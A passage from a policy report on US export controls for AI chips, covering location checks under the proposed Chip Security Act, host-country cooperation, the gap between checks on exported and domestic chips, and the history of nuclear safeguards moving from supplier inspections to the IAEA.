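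Singapore has also allowed American checks on its territory. American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed together in June 2025, according to the headline of The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). Singapore says it had opened its own investigation four months earlier and learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only through this check, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. In November 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the two governments were working out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", but complained that the United States had not supplied all the information Singapore requested, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

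Inspectors in Singapore would find few of the chips sold through it. Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its chip sales revenue to Singapore, but only 1 percent of the chips operate there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Wong says his government knows exactly how data centres use that 1 percent. Singapore's cooperation has so far brought it only a promise of further talks on "trusted access" to American technology, and its companies now need licences.

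### The Gulf: access with an expiry date

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has obtained much better terms. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department moved it into a group of close export-control partners and let its two main AI computing companies, G42 and Core42, buy advanced chips without a licence. Eight American companies operating there received the same treatment. The UAE has accepted an American export control officer, who works with local authorities against smuggling. G42 had also given up its investment in Huawei, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026).

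G42 and Core42 will lose their access on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or Commerce renews its approval. The rule does not specify what becoming an American company would involve. American export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). G42 has promised to comply with all requirements but has not committed to becoming American. June Park, a political economist, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approved status without restructuring its companies.

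In 2025 Saudi Arabia's AI company Humain won approval to buy as many chips as G42, the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Humain still has only a licence, which the Commerce Department can revoke for a particular product or user. Park suggests that Washington may find it easier to judge compliance in the UAE, because it is unclear whether Humain has a similar arrangement with an American officer. She also points to the UAE's closer defence ties.

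The UAE looks like the best example of a country that accepted oversight in exchange for chips. But *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Commerce also cited other reasons for easing exports, including the country's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and more than $1 trillion of investment there. Few countries could offer as much, so the case doesn't show that an ordinary host could get similar access just by accepting oversight.

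### Europe, India and the law on data

The European Union successfully opposed an earlier American system, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide and divided countries into tiers. The European Commission objected that some member states would get easier access than others. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, amid what Morrison Foerster describes as protests from industry and American partners and allies. No EU country is among the five that now need licences because of diversion risk, and the EU did not have to accept location checks in return. Its data centres must still provide customer information under the worldwide part of the November rule.

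That duty could conflict with European privacy law, because the names of a customer's owners are personal data. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign agency's order to hand over personal data has no force unless an international agreement supports it. Without such an agreement, a company can send the data only if it has another lawful ground. A timed reply is much less of a problem because it contains no names.

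Data localisation laws, which require certain data to stay in the country, raise similar questions. India's central bank, for example, has required payment companies since 2018 to store payment data only in India. A timed check on a bank's AI chips would not involve that data, but an audit of what the chips were doing might. The detailed usage readings that Nvidia's software sends abroad fall between these two cases, and regulators could reasonably disagree about whether such laws cover them.

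One solution would be to put the landmark server inside the host country and send BIS only a pass or fail result. But BIS would have to trust whoever ran the server, and might want to see the raw timing data when a result looked suspicious. The Act leaves the choice to Commerce, which would have to be flexible where data laws require it.

### Foreign inspectors on sovereign territory

The Act has no similar provision for countries that object to inspections. It accepts audits at the customer's site as a chip security mechanism but does not give American officials the right to enter a foreign building. Congress could not create that right, because international law requires the host government's consent for an official inspection on its territory. Singapore and the UAE have consented in different forms, and either could withdraw its consent.

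Private auditors avoid part of the problem because a customer can agree by contract to let them in, as with Nvidia's planned checks after delivery. But the auditors are still subject to local law, so a host government could forbid a data centre to reveal certain information or insist that its own officials attend.

Some computing sites may have even stronger legal protection. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg that Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian approval. The Gulf states are interested in similar "digital embassies", according to EnterpriseAM. If a digital embassy held American AI chips, an auditor might need permission from both the state that owned the data and the host country. The Estonian arrangement shows that two friendly governments can agree in advance on who may enter a sensitive site.

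### Easier access in return for verification

Supporters of location checks say that host countries that accept them could have more chips approved with less delay, because the United States could tell whether the chips had stayed where they should. The U.S. House of Representatives' June text would take a small step in this direction by requiring Commerce's first report to Congress to include "any recommendations" for more flexible controls on the countries that could receive, re-export or transfer chips with security mechanisms. Later reports would have to do the same for chips with enhanced mechanisms.

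The word "any" lets Commerce recommend nothing, and any recommendations it did make would not be binding. The first report would also come late for host countries. If the President signs the Act in mid-December, the report is due in July 2027, five months after existing data centres must have their new licences and three months after the special access of G42 and Core42 expires.

The November rule moved away from the bargain in one respect by abolishing the Data Center Validated End-User programme, with its inventory logs and regular reports. Its main exemption now depends on the owner's nationality. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia can receive chips without a licence, subject to monthly reports, while a Malaysian-owned one with equally good records needs a licence. A Malaysian company could reasonably conclude that American ownership matters more than proof of where its chips are.

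Commerce could make a more convincing offer by stating in the regulations what a host country gets for each check it accepts. For example, it could promise a decision within 30 days for data centres that pass timed checks and random inspections. It could also ask less of countries with good records.

### Will buyers switch suppliers?

Opponents argue that tracking will drive customers away whatever the United States offers. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade group, predicts that Chinese companies would market their products as "tracking-free". In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, he calls foreign worries about American technology "unfounded" but expects the mandate to make them worse. He also objected to a mention of workload verification that is not in the June text.

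Opponents cite the satellite industry as a precedent. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, called "ITAR-free" after the regulations they avoided. A former congressman who voted for the change recalls this in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) and fears a repeat with AI chips. The comparison is a fair warning about the long run, but those rules treated a commercial product as a weapon, a much heavier burden than answering a location ping, and satellite makers could find parts elsewhere. No rival chip yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell for training, according to EnterpriseAM, and AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approvals.

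There is little evidence that buyers have switched away from American AI chips because of tracking. Flynn points to countries that are replacing American software but names no buyer that has done this with chips. Townhall reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Those sales were in China, where both governments have discouraged purchases from Nvidia, so they don't show what a Malaysian or Indian buyer would do. Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023, well before the bill. G42 moved in the opposite direction by giving up Huawei.

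The mandate is not yet in force, so no buyer has had to choose between a tracked American chip and an untracked Chinese one. Huawei may also have few chips to export while it can't meet demand at home. A fairer test would be to follow new data-centre orders in Southeast Asia for a few years after Commerce issues its rule, and to separate the effect of location checks from that of the licence requirement, which gives buyers a much stronger reason to look elsewhere.

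### From a host's consent to a rival's

Host countries' consent is weak evidence that China would agree to anything similar. Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE have all cooperated while depending on American chips, and the United States can punish countries that refuse. They also have less at stake than China would, because a check on a data centre in Malaysia is mainly meant to catch smugglers and Chinese customers, not to limit Malaysia's own military or its most advanced research. China would be opening its own programme to inspection, has domestic chips to fall back on, and would expect to inspect American data centres in return.

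Malaysia's and Singapore's objections may be a better guide to what China would accept. Both countries stand to lose a great deal by refusing to cooperate, yet both complain that the United States asks for help without sharing what it knows. Singapore also insists on applying its own law through its own police. China would probably demand at least as much, so an American programme that can't satisfy Singapore on these points has little chance of satisfying China. Giving Malaysia the list of buyers it has requested would be a small first step, and it would show whether BIS can share such records with a foreign government.

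## Checks on exported chips only, and what equal obligations would mean

The U.S. House of Representatives' June 2026 text does not direct the Secretary of Commerce to apply any of its requirements to AI chips in the United States. Data centres in Malaysia and Singapore would therefore undergo checks that American data centres don't have to. The reciprocity gap is the difference between duties that apply only to exported chips and duties that bind all parties, including the exporter at home.

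The gap has three parts: whose chips are checked, who runs the checks and sees the data, and who can punish whom. Closing one part can leave the others open. If Congress extended the checks to every American data centre, coverage would improve greatly, but BIS would still hold the data, and China would have no American results to examine or act on.

### The domestic exemption

Like the clause on kill switches, the exemption doesn't stop Commerce from acting under another law. The clause that lets Commerce keep a record of chips doesn't mention exports. But Commerce could demand information for the record only about chips going to foreign countries or changing hands there, so the owner of an American data centre wouldn't have to provide any information.

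Congress had not published the final wording by 4 December 2026, but the exemption probably remains, because Eastland describes a requirement for chips "sent abroad".

Domestic chips have not reached China, which gives an export agency an obvious reason to exempt them, but some smugglers buy their chips in the United States. The Texas businessman who exported H100s as "Computer Servers" would have been unlikely to install a location check first, and BIS would have had no record showing that the chips had disappeared. Covering domestic and exported chips equally might therefore help export enforcement as well as a treaty.

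The exemption is mainly a legal limit, not a technical one. A manufacturer that added a location check to its firmware would probably use that firmware on chips sold in the United States too, because maintaining two versions costs more. The June text would also have Commerce develop incentives for "industry-wide incorporation" of chip security mechanisms. Many chips in the United States might then be able to answer a timed challenge without anyone having the authority to send one.

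### How much computing the checks would reach

Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States, 10 percent in China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18 percent in all other countries, according to Epoch AI's analysis of customs and production data.

| Location | Share of AI computing since 2022 | What an export-only scheme could check |
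|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | Nothing |
| China | About 10% | New chips imported under licence, if any |
| All other countries | About 18% | Chips exported, re-exported or transferred after the rule takes effect |

The scheme would miss nearly all of the 82 percent in the United States and China, the countries whose compliance would matter most in a treaty between them. For example, it would not cover SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, because the site is in the United States. It would also miss Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, because that site uses Chinese chips in China.

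Even the 18 percent is an upper limit, since the rule would apply to few chips already abroad. New chips would soon outnumber old ones, however. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued, the share of all computing power sold since the rule took effect would be:

after one year: 1 − 1/2.5 = 60 percent

after two years: 1 − 1/2.5² = 84 percent

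If third countries still received 18 percent of the total, the scheme could cover about 11 percent of the world's AI computing after one year and 15 percent after two. This assumes that every exporter complies and that owners retire few chips.

American companies own some of the chips in third countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that large American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. These companies could comply by formally stating that they still control their chips. If they owned half of the computing in third countries, timed checks or outside audits might cover only 9 percent of the world's AI computing.

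China's share is the least certain of these figures. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese users have about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including computing rented abroad, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That would be 14 percent of a world total of 20 million, with a range of 9 to 24 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese AI systems as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and China reveals little about its infrastructure. Even if China's share were 24 percent, a scheme limited to exported chips would miss most of the world's computing.

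### Chips from other makers

Nvidia shipped about 65.5 percent of the computing power sold by five leading chip designers in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, a sponsored graphic. Google's share was about 22 percent, AMD's and Amazon's about 5 percent each, and Huawei's about 3 percent. A scheme that depended on Nvidia's keys would therefore miss about a third of new computing power even if every country joined. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total.

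The Act could cover American-designed chips from any of these companies once they were exported. The United States might also claim authority over some Chinese-made chips as foreign goods made with American technology, but Huawei would have no reason to install an American location check. The June text would require Commerce to assess each year how well foreign chips compete with American ones, but not to find out where the foreign chips are.

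Huawei's chips matter despite its small share of world sales. It shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025. At the speed used in the earlier training example, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 22 days. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. But Nvidia's output is growing so fast that 1 percent of it could still be enough to break a treaty.

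Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts Huawei's chips but not those of the other Chinese companies that make AI chips. Treaty inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese factories or their production records, which location checks on American exports would not provide.

### Who controls the checks and who can punish

The Chip Security Act would leave nearly every decision to the American government. Commerce would choose the mechanisms, decide which companies were reliable and hold any record of where the chips were. Under a provision carried over from the 2018 export control law, much of the information that companies submit would stay secret unless the Secretary decided that releasing it was in the national interest. Another provision from that law would exempt export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules that let people challenge a federal agency in court. A Malaysian data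 centre that BIS had wrongly suspected would have few ways to see the evidence or contest it.

The power to punish is equally one-sided. Violating the chip security requirements would count as violating the 2018 law, which allows prison sentences of up to 20 years for deliberate offences. BIS could also stop a company from buying more chips. If an American company carried out a training run banned by a treaty, China would have no comparable power. It could retaliate, for example by restricting exports of rare-earth minerals, but it would have no agreed evidence to justify this to other countries.

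These arrangements are normal for an export rule, because a seller may attach conditions and a buyer may refuse them. They become a problem if the same system is meant to verify that the seller is also keeping a promise.

### A Chinese tool in an American data centre

One way to judge whether a check is reciprocal is to imagine the roles reversed. Suppose American cloud companies depended on Chinese AI chips, and China required them to install software that reported each chip's identity, approximate location and usage to a company in Shenzhen. The Chinese government could audit the results, but the US government could not see them. American rules on similar technology suggest that the US government would refuse.

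Telecommunications is the clearest case. Section 889 of a 2018 defence law bars federal agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Chinese telecoms equipment, even in work unrelated to the contract. Huawei and ZTE are the main suppliers affected. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new equipment from both companies. Congress has provided nearly $5 billion to help smaller phone companies remove the two suppliers' equipment from their networks.

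Another law, Section 5949 of the defence act for fiscal year 2023, applies to chips themselves. It will stop federal agencies from buying electronics that contain semiconductors from three Chinese manufacturers, including SMIC, which makes AI chips for Huawei. According to National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips*, the law reflects a fear that adversaries could add back doors or malicious firmware during production. China's internet regulator expressed much the same fear about Nvidia's H20. The American ban is due to begin in December 2027, about when the first location rule could take effect.

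Section 5949 is narrower than the telecoms law because government contractors may still use the Chinese chips in their other work. But the rule proposed in February 2026 would cover even very small federal purchases and federal purchases of ordinary products sold in shops.

BIS, the bureau that would run the location checks, also issued the rule on connected vehicles. In January 2025 it banned certain passenger-car software linked to China or Russia from model year 2027, and equipment that connects cars to outside networks from model year 2030. BIS feared that such systems could collect sensitive data or let an adversary control a car remotely, but it did not require evidence that a particular manufacturer had done either. According to PolicyRisk, the Senate's defence bill would also require a plan to deal with equipment and computing facilities on the American power grid that foreign adversaries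 control.

An American official could fairly reply that a timed ping reveals much less than a car's cameras or a telephone network. But Nvidia's software also reports how heavily each chip is used, and American officials would surely worry about what a Chinese version might do after an update. So the United States would almost certainly reject the tool described here. It might still accept a simple timing device that its own engineers had examined and could operate.

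### Three meanings of equality

Identical duties might, for example, require both countries to register every AI chip and let the other side test a random sample. Such a rule is easy to state, but the burden would depend on how much computing each country had. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Applying Epoch AI's figures for each country's share of that total gives roughly 12.3 million in the United States and 1.7 million in China.

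Suppose each side wants a 95 percent chance of detecting it if 10,000 of the other's chips are missing, and treats each H100-equivalent as one chip. By the earlier sampling formula, Chinese inspectors would need to request about 3,700 chips in the United States, while American inspectors would need to request about 500 in China. If each side could request only 500, the United States would be much more likely than China to detect that many missing chips.

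An equal ceiling of 3 million H100-equivalents per country would make the United States switch off about three quarters of its computing power, while China could keep all of its own, even counting Juniewicz's median estimate of smuggled chips. That difference will probably last for some time. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI judges it unlikely that smuggling will supply the millions of chips needed to narrow the gap significantly. An equal limit on the size of a training run would be easier for Washington to accept, since American companies could keep their chips and use them for other work.

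The two countries could also accept different duties of comparable weight. TSMC makes most leading American-designed chips, and their designers publish financial results, so outsiders can estimate production fairly well. They know less about Chinese factories, but the United States has many more data centres. A treaty might therefore give inspectors more access to factories in China and to data centres in the United States. China might also declare its smuggled chips in exchange for a promise that nobody would be prosecuted for buying them. Negotiators would find it hard to agree on the relative value of these concessions, and either government's opponents at home could easily call the deal unfair.

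### How Washington and Moscow matched their inspections

American and Soviet negotiators solved a similar problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The ban applied equally to both countries, but the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Each country could carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five. Each could also keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The two countries had the same rights even though American inspectors had more to check at Votkinsk than Soviet inspectors had at Magna, because the Soviet Union was still building a permitted long-range missile at Votkinsk that resembled a banned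 one.

The treaty also offers a precedent for inspections in host countries. The United States had based its missiles in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, and all five agreed to admit Soviet inspectors. A comparable arrangement for AI chips would let Chinese inspectors check American-owned chips in Malaysia. The Chip Security Act does not provide for such inspections.

New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, shows how the three parts of reciprocity fit together:

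| Part of the gap | New START | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Long-range nuclear missiles and bombers of both countries | Exported AI chips |
| Control | Each country could make 18 inspections a year, and both exchanged data every six months | The United States sets the rules and can hold the records |
| Consequence | Both could raise disputes in a joint commission, withhold their own cooperation or withdraw | The United States can prosecute companies and refuse licences |

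The treaty also had a small registry, which gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier that the other side's inspectors could check against the declared list. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States responded by withholding most of its data from Russia. Neither country had to go to the other's courts or accept the other's account of what happened.

These rules suited hundreds of large weapons that belonged to governments, whereas AI chips number in the millions and mostly belong to companies. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, so 18 visits a year would reach about one in 300. The missile treaties are therefore a better model for giving each side the same rights than for deciding how many inspections an AI treaty would need.

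### When states accept unequal duties

The weaker side may still accept an unequal system if it gets enough in return. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries accepted inspections that the five recognised nuclear powers did not have to, partly in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology. The United Arab Emirates similarly accepted an American export control officer while its companies were seeking advanced chips.

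China has accepted unequal terms before. When it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it agreed to eight years of annual compliance reviews. It also let other members limit surges of Chinese imports for twelve years under easier conditions than they applied to one another. China accepted these terms because membership gave its exporters more secure access to foreign markets and because the terms were temporary.

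The precedent shows that Beijing does not reject every unequal bargain on principle. But a trade review did not expose secret military research, and China had no comparable alternative to the world market. For a similar bargain on AI, the United States would have to offer something China badly wanted. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, since sellers have sought licences to send millions of them to Chinese buyers, but the AI Overwatch Act would block exports of the best ones.

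A limit on American AI development might be worth even more to China. China has much less computing power, so it could gain from a rule that slowed both countries, even if it had to accept more inspections. For the same reason, American officials might see little point in agreeing to equal terms while the United States is ahead. They would have to believe that the danger from unrestricted development outweighed the value of the lead.

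### Objections to checks at home

American companies have opposed location checks on exports, and some of their objections would also apply to domestic checks. In Townhall, the former congressman argues that new mandates would raise costs and create uncertainty for chip companies. He also fears that lost foreign sales would leave them less money for research. Domestic checks would extend the costs to the largest market, but buyers in Malaysia or India could no longer argue that the United States had singled them out.

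Congress would also need a different legal basis. A company in Texas doesn't need an export licence to buy AI chips for use in Texas, so Congress could not make a location check a condition of the licence. It would have to impose a new duty on domestic owners. Physical inspections would raise constitutional questions, because the Supreme Court held in 1978 that federal workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in.

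The strongest resistance would probably come from security agencies and AI developers who did not want foreign inspectors near secret models or military systems. The United States accepted international inspections of private industry when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, which imposes the same basic duties on every member. But the American law implementing the convention lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids sending samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories. If Congress attached the same conditions to an AI treaty, China could demand them too. Either government could then keep inspectors out of the data centres that most worried its rival, and neither could send a suspicious chip to its own laboratories for examination.

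## How supplier inspections became international nuclear safeguards

Nuclear energy is the clearest case of a supplier's inspections becoming international. In the 1950s the United States sold reactors and fuel on condition that American inspectors could check how buyers used them. By the end of the 1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body in Vienna, did most of these inspections, and about a hundred states had agreed by treaty to let its inspectors in.

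Nuclear safeguards are the records, measurements, seals, cameras and visits that help inspectors tell whether anyone has diverted uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to weapons. Safeguards are supplier-imposed when a seller makes them a condition of sale, much as the Chip Security Act would make checks for diversion a condition of export.

### American reactors and American inspectors

The United States originally wanted an international system. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share basic atomic science once countries had devised "reciprocal" safeguards (Fischer 2007, *Nuclear Safeguards*). The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on any safeguards, and most American nuclear technology stayed secret until President Eisenhower launched his "Atoms for Peace" policy in December 1953. He proposed an international agency that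 would take nuclear material from the great powers' stocks and distribute it for peaceful use.

Governments took nearly four years to set up the agency. Meanwhile, from 1955, the United States signed numerous agreements with individual countries, in which the buyer promised not to use American material or equipment for weapons. Under the agreements for power reactors, American officials could usually review a reactor's design, demand operating records and inspect the plant. If the buyer broke the terms, the United States could stop supplies and ask for its material back.

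Buyers accepted these terms because no other Western country had as much to sell. American reactors also ran on enriched uranium (uranium with an increased share of the atoms that split easily), which few countries could make. Most buyers were friendly with the United States and had no plans for a bomb, so they gave up little by accepting inspections.

### The clause that allowed a handover

Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* describes in detail how control passed to the IAEA. He helped negotiate the agency's founding Statute and worked there until 1981, so he knew the people involved but was hardly neutral about its value.

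Twelve countries wrote most of the IAEA's Statute in Washington in early 1956. The United States proposed inspection rules modelled on its own supply agreements, and most of them stayed in the final text. The Statute let inspectors visit all relevant places and see all relevant data at any time. If a country cheated, the agency's Board of Governors had to report it to the UN Security Council and could impose limited penalties, such as cutting off the agency's help.

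The handover depended on one clause in the IAEA's Statute, which lets the agency apply safeguards "at the request of the parties, to any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The United States and a buyer could therefore ask the agency to take over their inspections without negotiating a new treaty with everyone else. Thailand, apparently prompted by the United States, added a provision letting a state invite inspectors into any of its own nuclear activities. Sceptical delegates wondered what government would inflict safeguards on itself. The provision later became a legal basis for inspecting most of the world's civilian plants, including some in the United States.

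India led the opposition. Its delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, attacked a draft rule that would have made countries deposit spare plutonium with the IAEA. He said it would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the members of the Board, dominate the states that received help. India also complained that safeguards on natural uranium would favour countries with their own mines, and that if inspections applied to every new generation of material made from the original supply, a country that accepted help once would never be free of them. Several developing countries compared the system to colonialism. India lost most of these arguments, but it obtained wording that limited the IAEA's rights to those relevant to each project.

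### How the supplier's own scheme held the agency back

When the IAEA opened in 1957, it had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard", as Fischer later wrote in the agency's magazine. The United States kept supplying other countries directly, partly because Congress wanted to choose the recipients and distrusted an agency with Soviet members.

In 1958 the United States went further and agreed to let Euratom, the nuclear energy community of six West European countries, inspect American supplies with its own staff. Sterling Cole, the American who headed the IAEA, protested to Eisenhower. The American member of the IAEA's Board warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". But the State Department wanted to strengthen Western Europe and tie West Germany to it, and Euratom already had a working inspection system. The deal kept IAEA inspectors out of most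 of Western Europe for nearly twenty years.

It also gave the Soviet Union less reason to support the IAEA, since the agency could not inspect West Germany, the country that worried Moscow most. Supplier-imposed safeguards gave the international system its first rules, but they also competed with it for several years. An American location check for chips could likewise compete with an international one if it worked well enough that Washington saw no need for a shared check.

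### Japan asks for international inspectors

Japan and Canada gave the IAEA its first inspection job. Canada was supplying about three tons of natural uranium for a Japanese research reactor, and the two governments wanted to break a deadlock in Vienna, where India and the Soviet Union had opposed even creating a safeguards division. The Board spent 25 meetings debating whether to hire its first staff. In January 1959 it approved special rules for the Japanese reactor by 16 votes to 2.

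General rules followed in 1961. They covered only reactors with a heat output of up to 100 megawatts, mostly research reactors. A country could reject any inspector, would normally get at least a week's notice, and could choose the inspector's route. According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, an academic research programme, the rules were nonetheless the first common standard, reached after years of disagreement among Western suppliers about how intrusive inspections should be.

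In September 1963 the United States, Japan and the IAEA signed the first large transfer of inspections from a supplier country to the agency. The agreement put all American-supplied nuclear plants and fuel in Japan under IAEA inspection, including two large reactors and 11 smaller reactors and test assemblies. Japan had proposed the idea five years earlier. IAEA staff replaced American inspectors, and Japan sent its reports to the agency in Vienna. The United States suspended its inspection rights but did not give them up, and it could still refuse to sell more fuel.

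Every other American partner at first objected strenuously to the same change, according to Fischer. They apparently preferred American inspectors, whom they knew, to strangers who might come from a hostile country. The Rising Powers Initiative reports that American officials debated whether to force them and generally chose persuasion. But the partners needed American fuel and their agreements were coming up for amendment, and they reluctantly gave in.

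Malaysia or Saudi Arabia might have similar preferences about AI chips. An international inspectorate would probably employ Chinese, American and Russian staff, and a host country that trusts Washington more than Beijing may not see this as an improvement.

### The Soviet Union changes sides

Until 1963 the Soviet Union described safeguards as a spider's web that capitalists would use to strangle the nuclear progress of poorer countries. That June, its delegate told a surprised Board that his government had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task.

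Fischer thinks the main reason was Soviet fear of West Germany's growing nuclear programme. He also suggests that it mattered that relations with the United States had improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and that the Soviet Union had helped China towards a bomb before China became an enemy. Whichever reasons mattered most, the Soviet Union had concluded that it also gained from inspections in other countries, even though it had not become a customer of the United States.

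With both superpowers in favour, the work went much faster. New rules in 1965 covered reactors of any size, and the Board extended them to reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, in 1966 and to fuel factories in 1968. In mid-1964 the IAEA had agreements covering 36 reactors in 11 countries. By mid-1970 it had agreements with 32 countries, covering 82 reactors and other plants.

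### From inspecting supplies to inspecting states

Up to this point, inspections had applied to imported nuclear goods, so a country could have an imported reactor under safeguards and a home-built one next door that foreign inspectors could not enter. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, closed this gap for the states that joined it without nuclear weapons. Under the IAEA's model agreement of 1971, such a state accepts safeguards on all uranium, plutonium and similar material "in all peaceful nuclear activities", wherever the material came from.

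States that joined the treaty also made their promise to all the other members, rather than to a seller as buyers had before. Each state had to keep accounts of its nuclear material, which IAEA inspectors checked with their own measurements. When a state joined the NPT, the new inspections replaced those under its older supply agreements, usually with the supplier's consent.

Punishment also came to involve more than one government, and it became much less certain. The IAEA's Board can declare that a state has broken its agreement and report it to the Security Council. The agency itself can impose few penalties beyond withdrawing its help, and it cannot stop a state that is determined to build a bomb, as the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024) notes in a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the IAEA.

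States agreed partly because each would learn more about what its neighbours were doing. The treaty also promised them access to civilian technology, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. Industrial countries also won limits on the inspections. On routine visits, inspectors would see only agreed "strategic points" in a plant, which reduced the risk of exposing trade secrets.

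Many governments still thought it unfair that the five recognised nuclear powers were exempt from inspections. India called it discriminatory and never joined.

### Euratom keeps its own inspectors

The Euratom countries joined only on special terms. Their negotiators first proposed that Euratom do the inspecting and the IAEA make spot checks on Euratom. The IAEA refused because the treaty required IAEA safeguards. Under the compromise, both bodies inspect, Euratom spends more days at each plant than the IAEA, and a protocol limits duplicated work. Japan insisted on equally good terms and got them on condition that it build a national system as capable and independent as Euratom's.

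The IAEA said the reasons for the special terms were purely technical and organisational. Fischer calls this "a convenient fiction" and says the real purpose was to get West Germany and Japan to ratify the treaty. The talks were slow, and both agreements came into force only in 1977, seven years after the NPT.

Both arrangements gave local inspectors an important role without letting them replace the international ones. A government such as Singapore's, which insists on applying its own law to chip smuggling, might accept something similar. The nuclear compromise worked partly because the IAEA kept the right to take its own measurements. The equivalent for chips would be an international inspectorate's right to send its own timed challenges and open some of the servers.

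### What the American offer to be inspected achieved

Japan and the European countries also feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. Foreign inspectors would visit their plants and interrupt work, while American competitors would face no inspections. By late 1967 this complaint had become a serious obstacle to the NPT.

On 2 December 1967 President Johnson offered to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, a history and treaty text from the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, credits the two offers with helping to win over the main industrial countries. The State Department had good reason to praise the policy, but West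 Germany and Japan also publicly stressed the offers' importance.

The IAEA could not afford to accept the offer in full. Britain and the United States had as many eligible plants as all the states without nuclear weapons together, so inspecting every one would have doubled the cost of safeguards. Australia proposed concentrating inspections on plants with advanced designs or an important role in international competition.

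The agreement took effect in December 1980, thirteen years after Johnson's speech. The United States listed more than 200 plants, and the IAEA began with two power reactors and one fuel factory. It replaced them with others about every two years. By the end of 1984 every American factory making commercial reactor fuel had been inspected or at least had to submit records. From 1983 to 1985 inspectors could also enter a new enrichment plant in Ohio, sometimes without notice.

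These visits could not show that the United States was disarming, because the US government decided which plants were on the list, could remove a plant for national security reasons, and could move material from listed plants anywhere. The offer addressed a complaint about commercial fairness, and a few inspections were enough for that. All five recognised nuclear powers now have such agreements, according to the Arms Control Association.

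Under a similar offer for AI chips, the United States would list commercial American data centres and let foreign or international inspectors choose a few to inspect. This might satisfy a Malaysian company that resents being checked when its American competitors are not, but China would learn very little from it about secret American projects.

### India's test and the suppliers' response

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that was not under IAEA safeguards. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes and insisted that the explosion was peaceful, but Canada considered it a breach of their agreement.

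The main exporting countries began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1977 they published common export conditions, including IAEA inspection of plants built with transferred technology and restraint in selling equipment for enrichment or reprocessing. The group met in private, which annoyed the importing countries. At a treaty conference in 1980, some of them argued that the group's rules violated their NPT right to civilian nuclear technology.

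A 1978 US law went further. It generally allowed exports of nuclear fuel and equipment to non-nuclear states only if they accepted full-scope safeguards, meaning inspections of all their nuclear material, including what they had made themselves. The law also required the government to renegotiate nearly all its existing nuclear agreements.

Yugoslavia had formally bought an American reactor through the IAEA, although the real supplier was the American manufacturer. The IAEA's involvement gave Yugoslavia little protection when the US government demanded new terms. A delegation of Yugoslav ministers and ambassadors went to Vienna to protest, and the IAEA's head raised the matter with the American vice-president, without success.

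### The Tarapur fuel dispute

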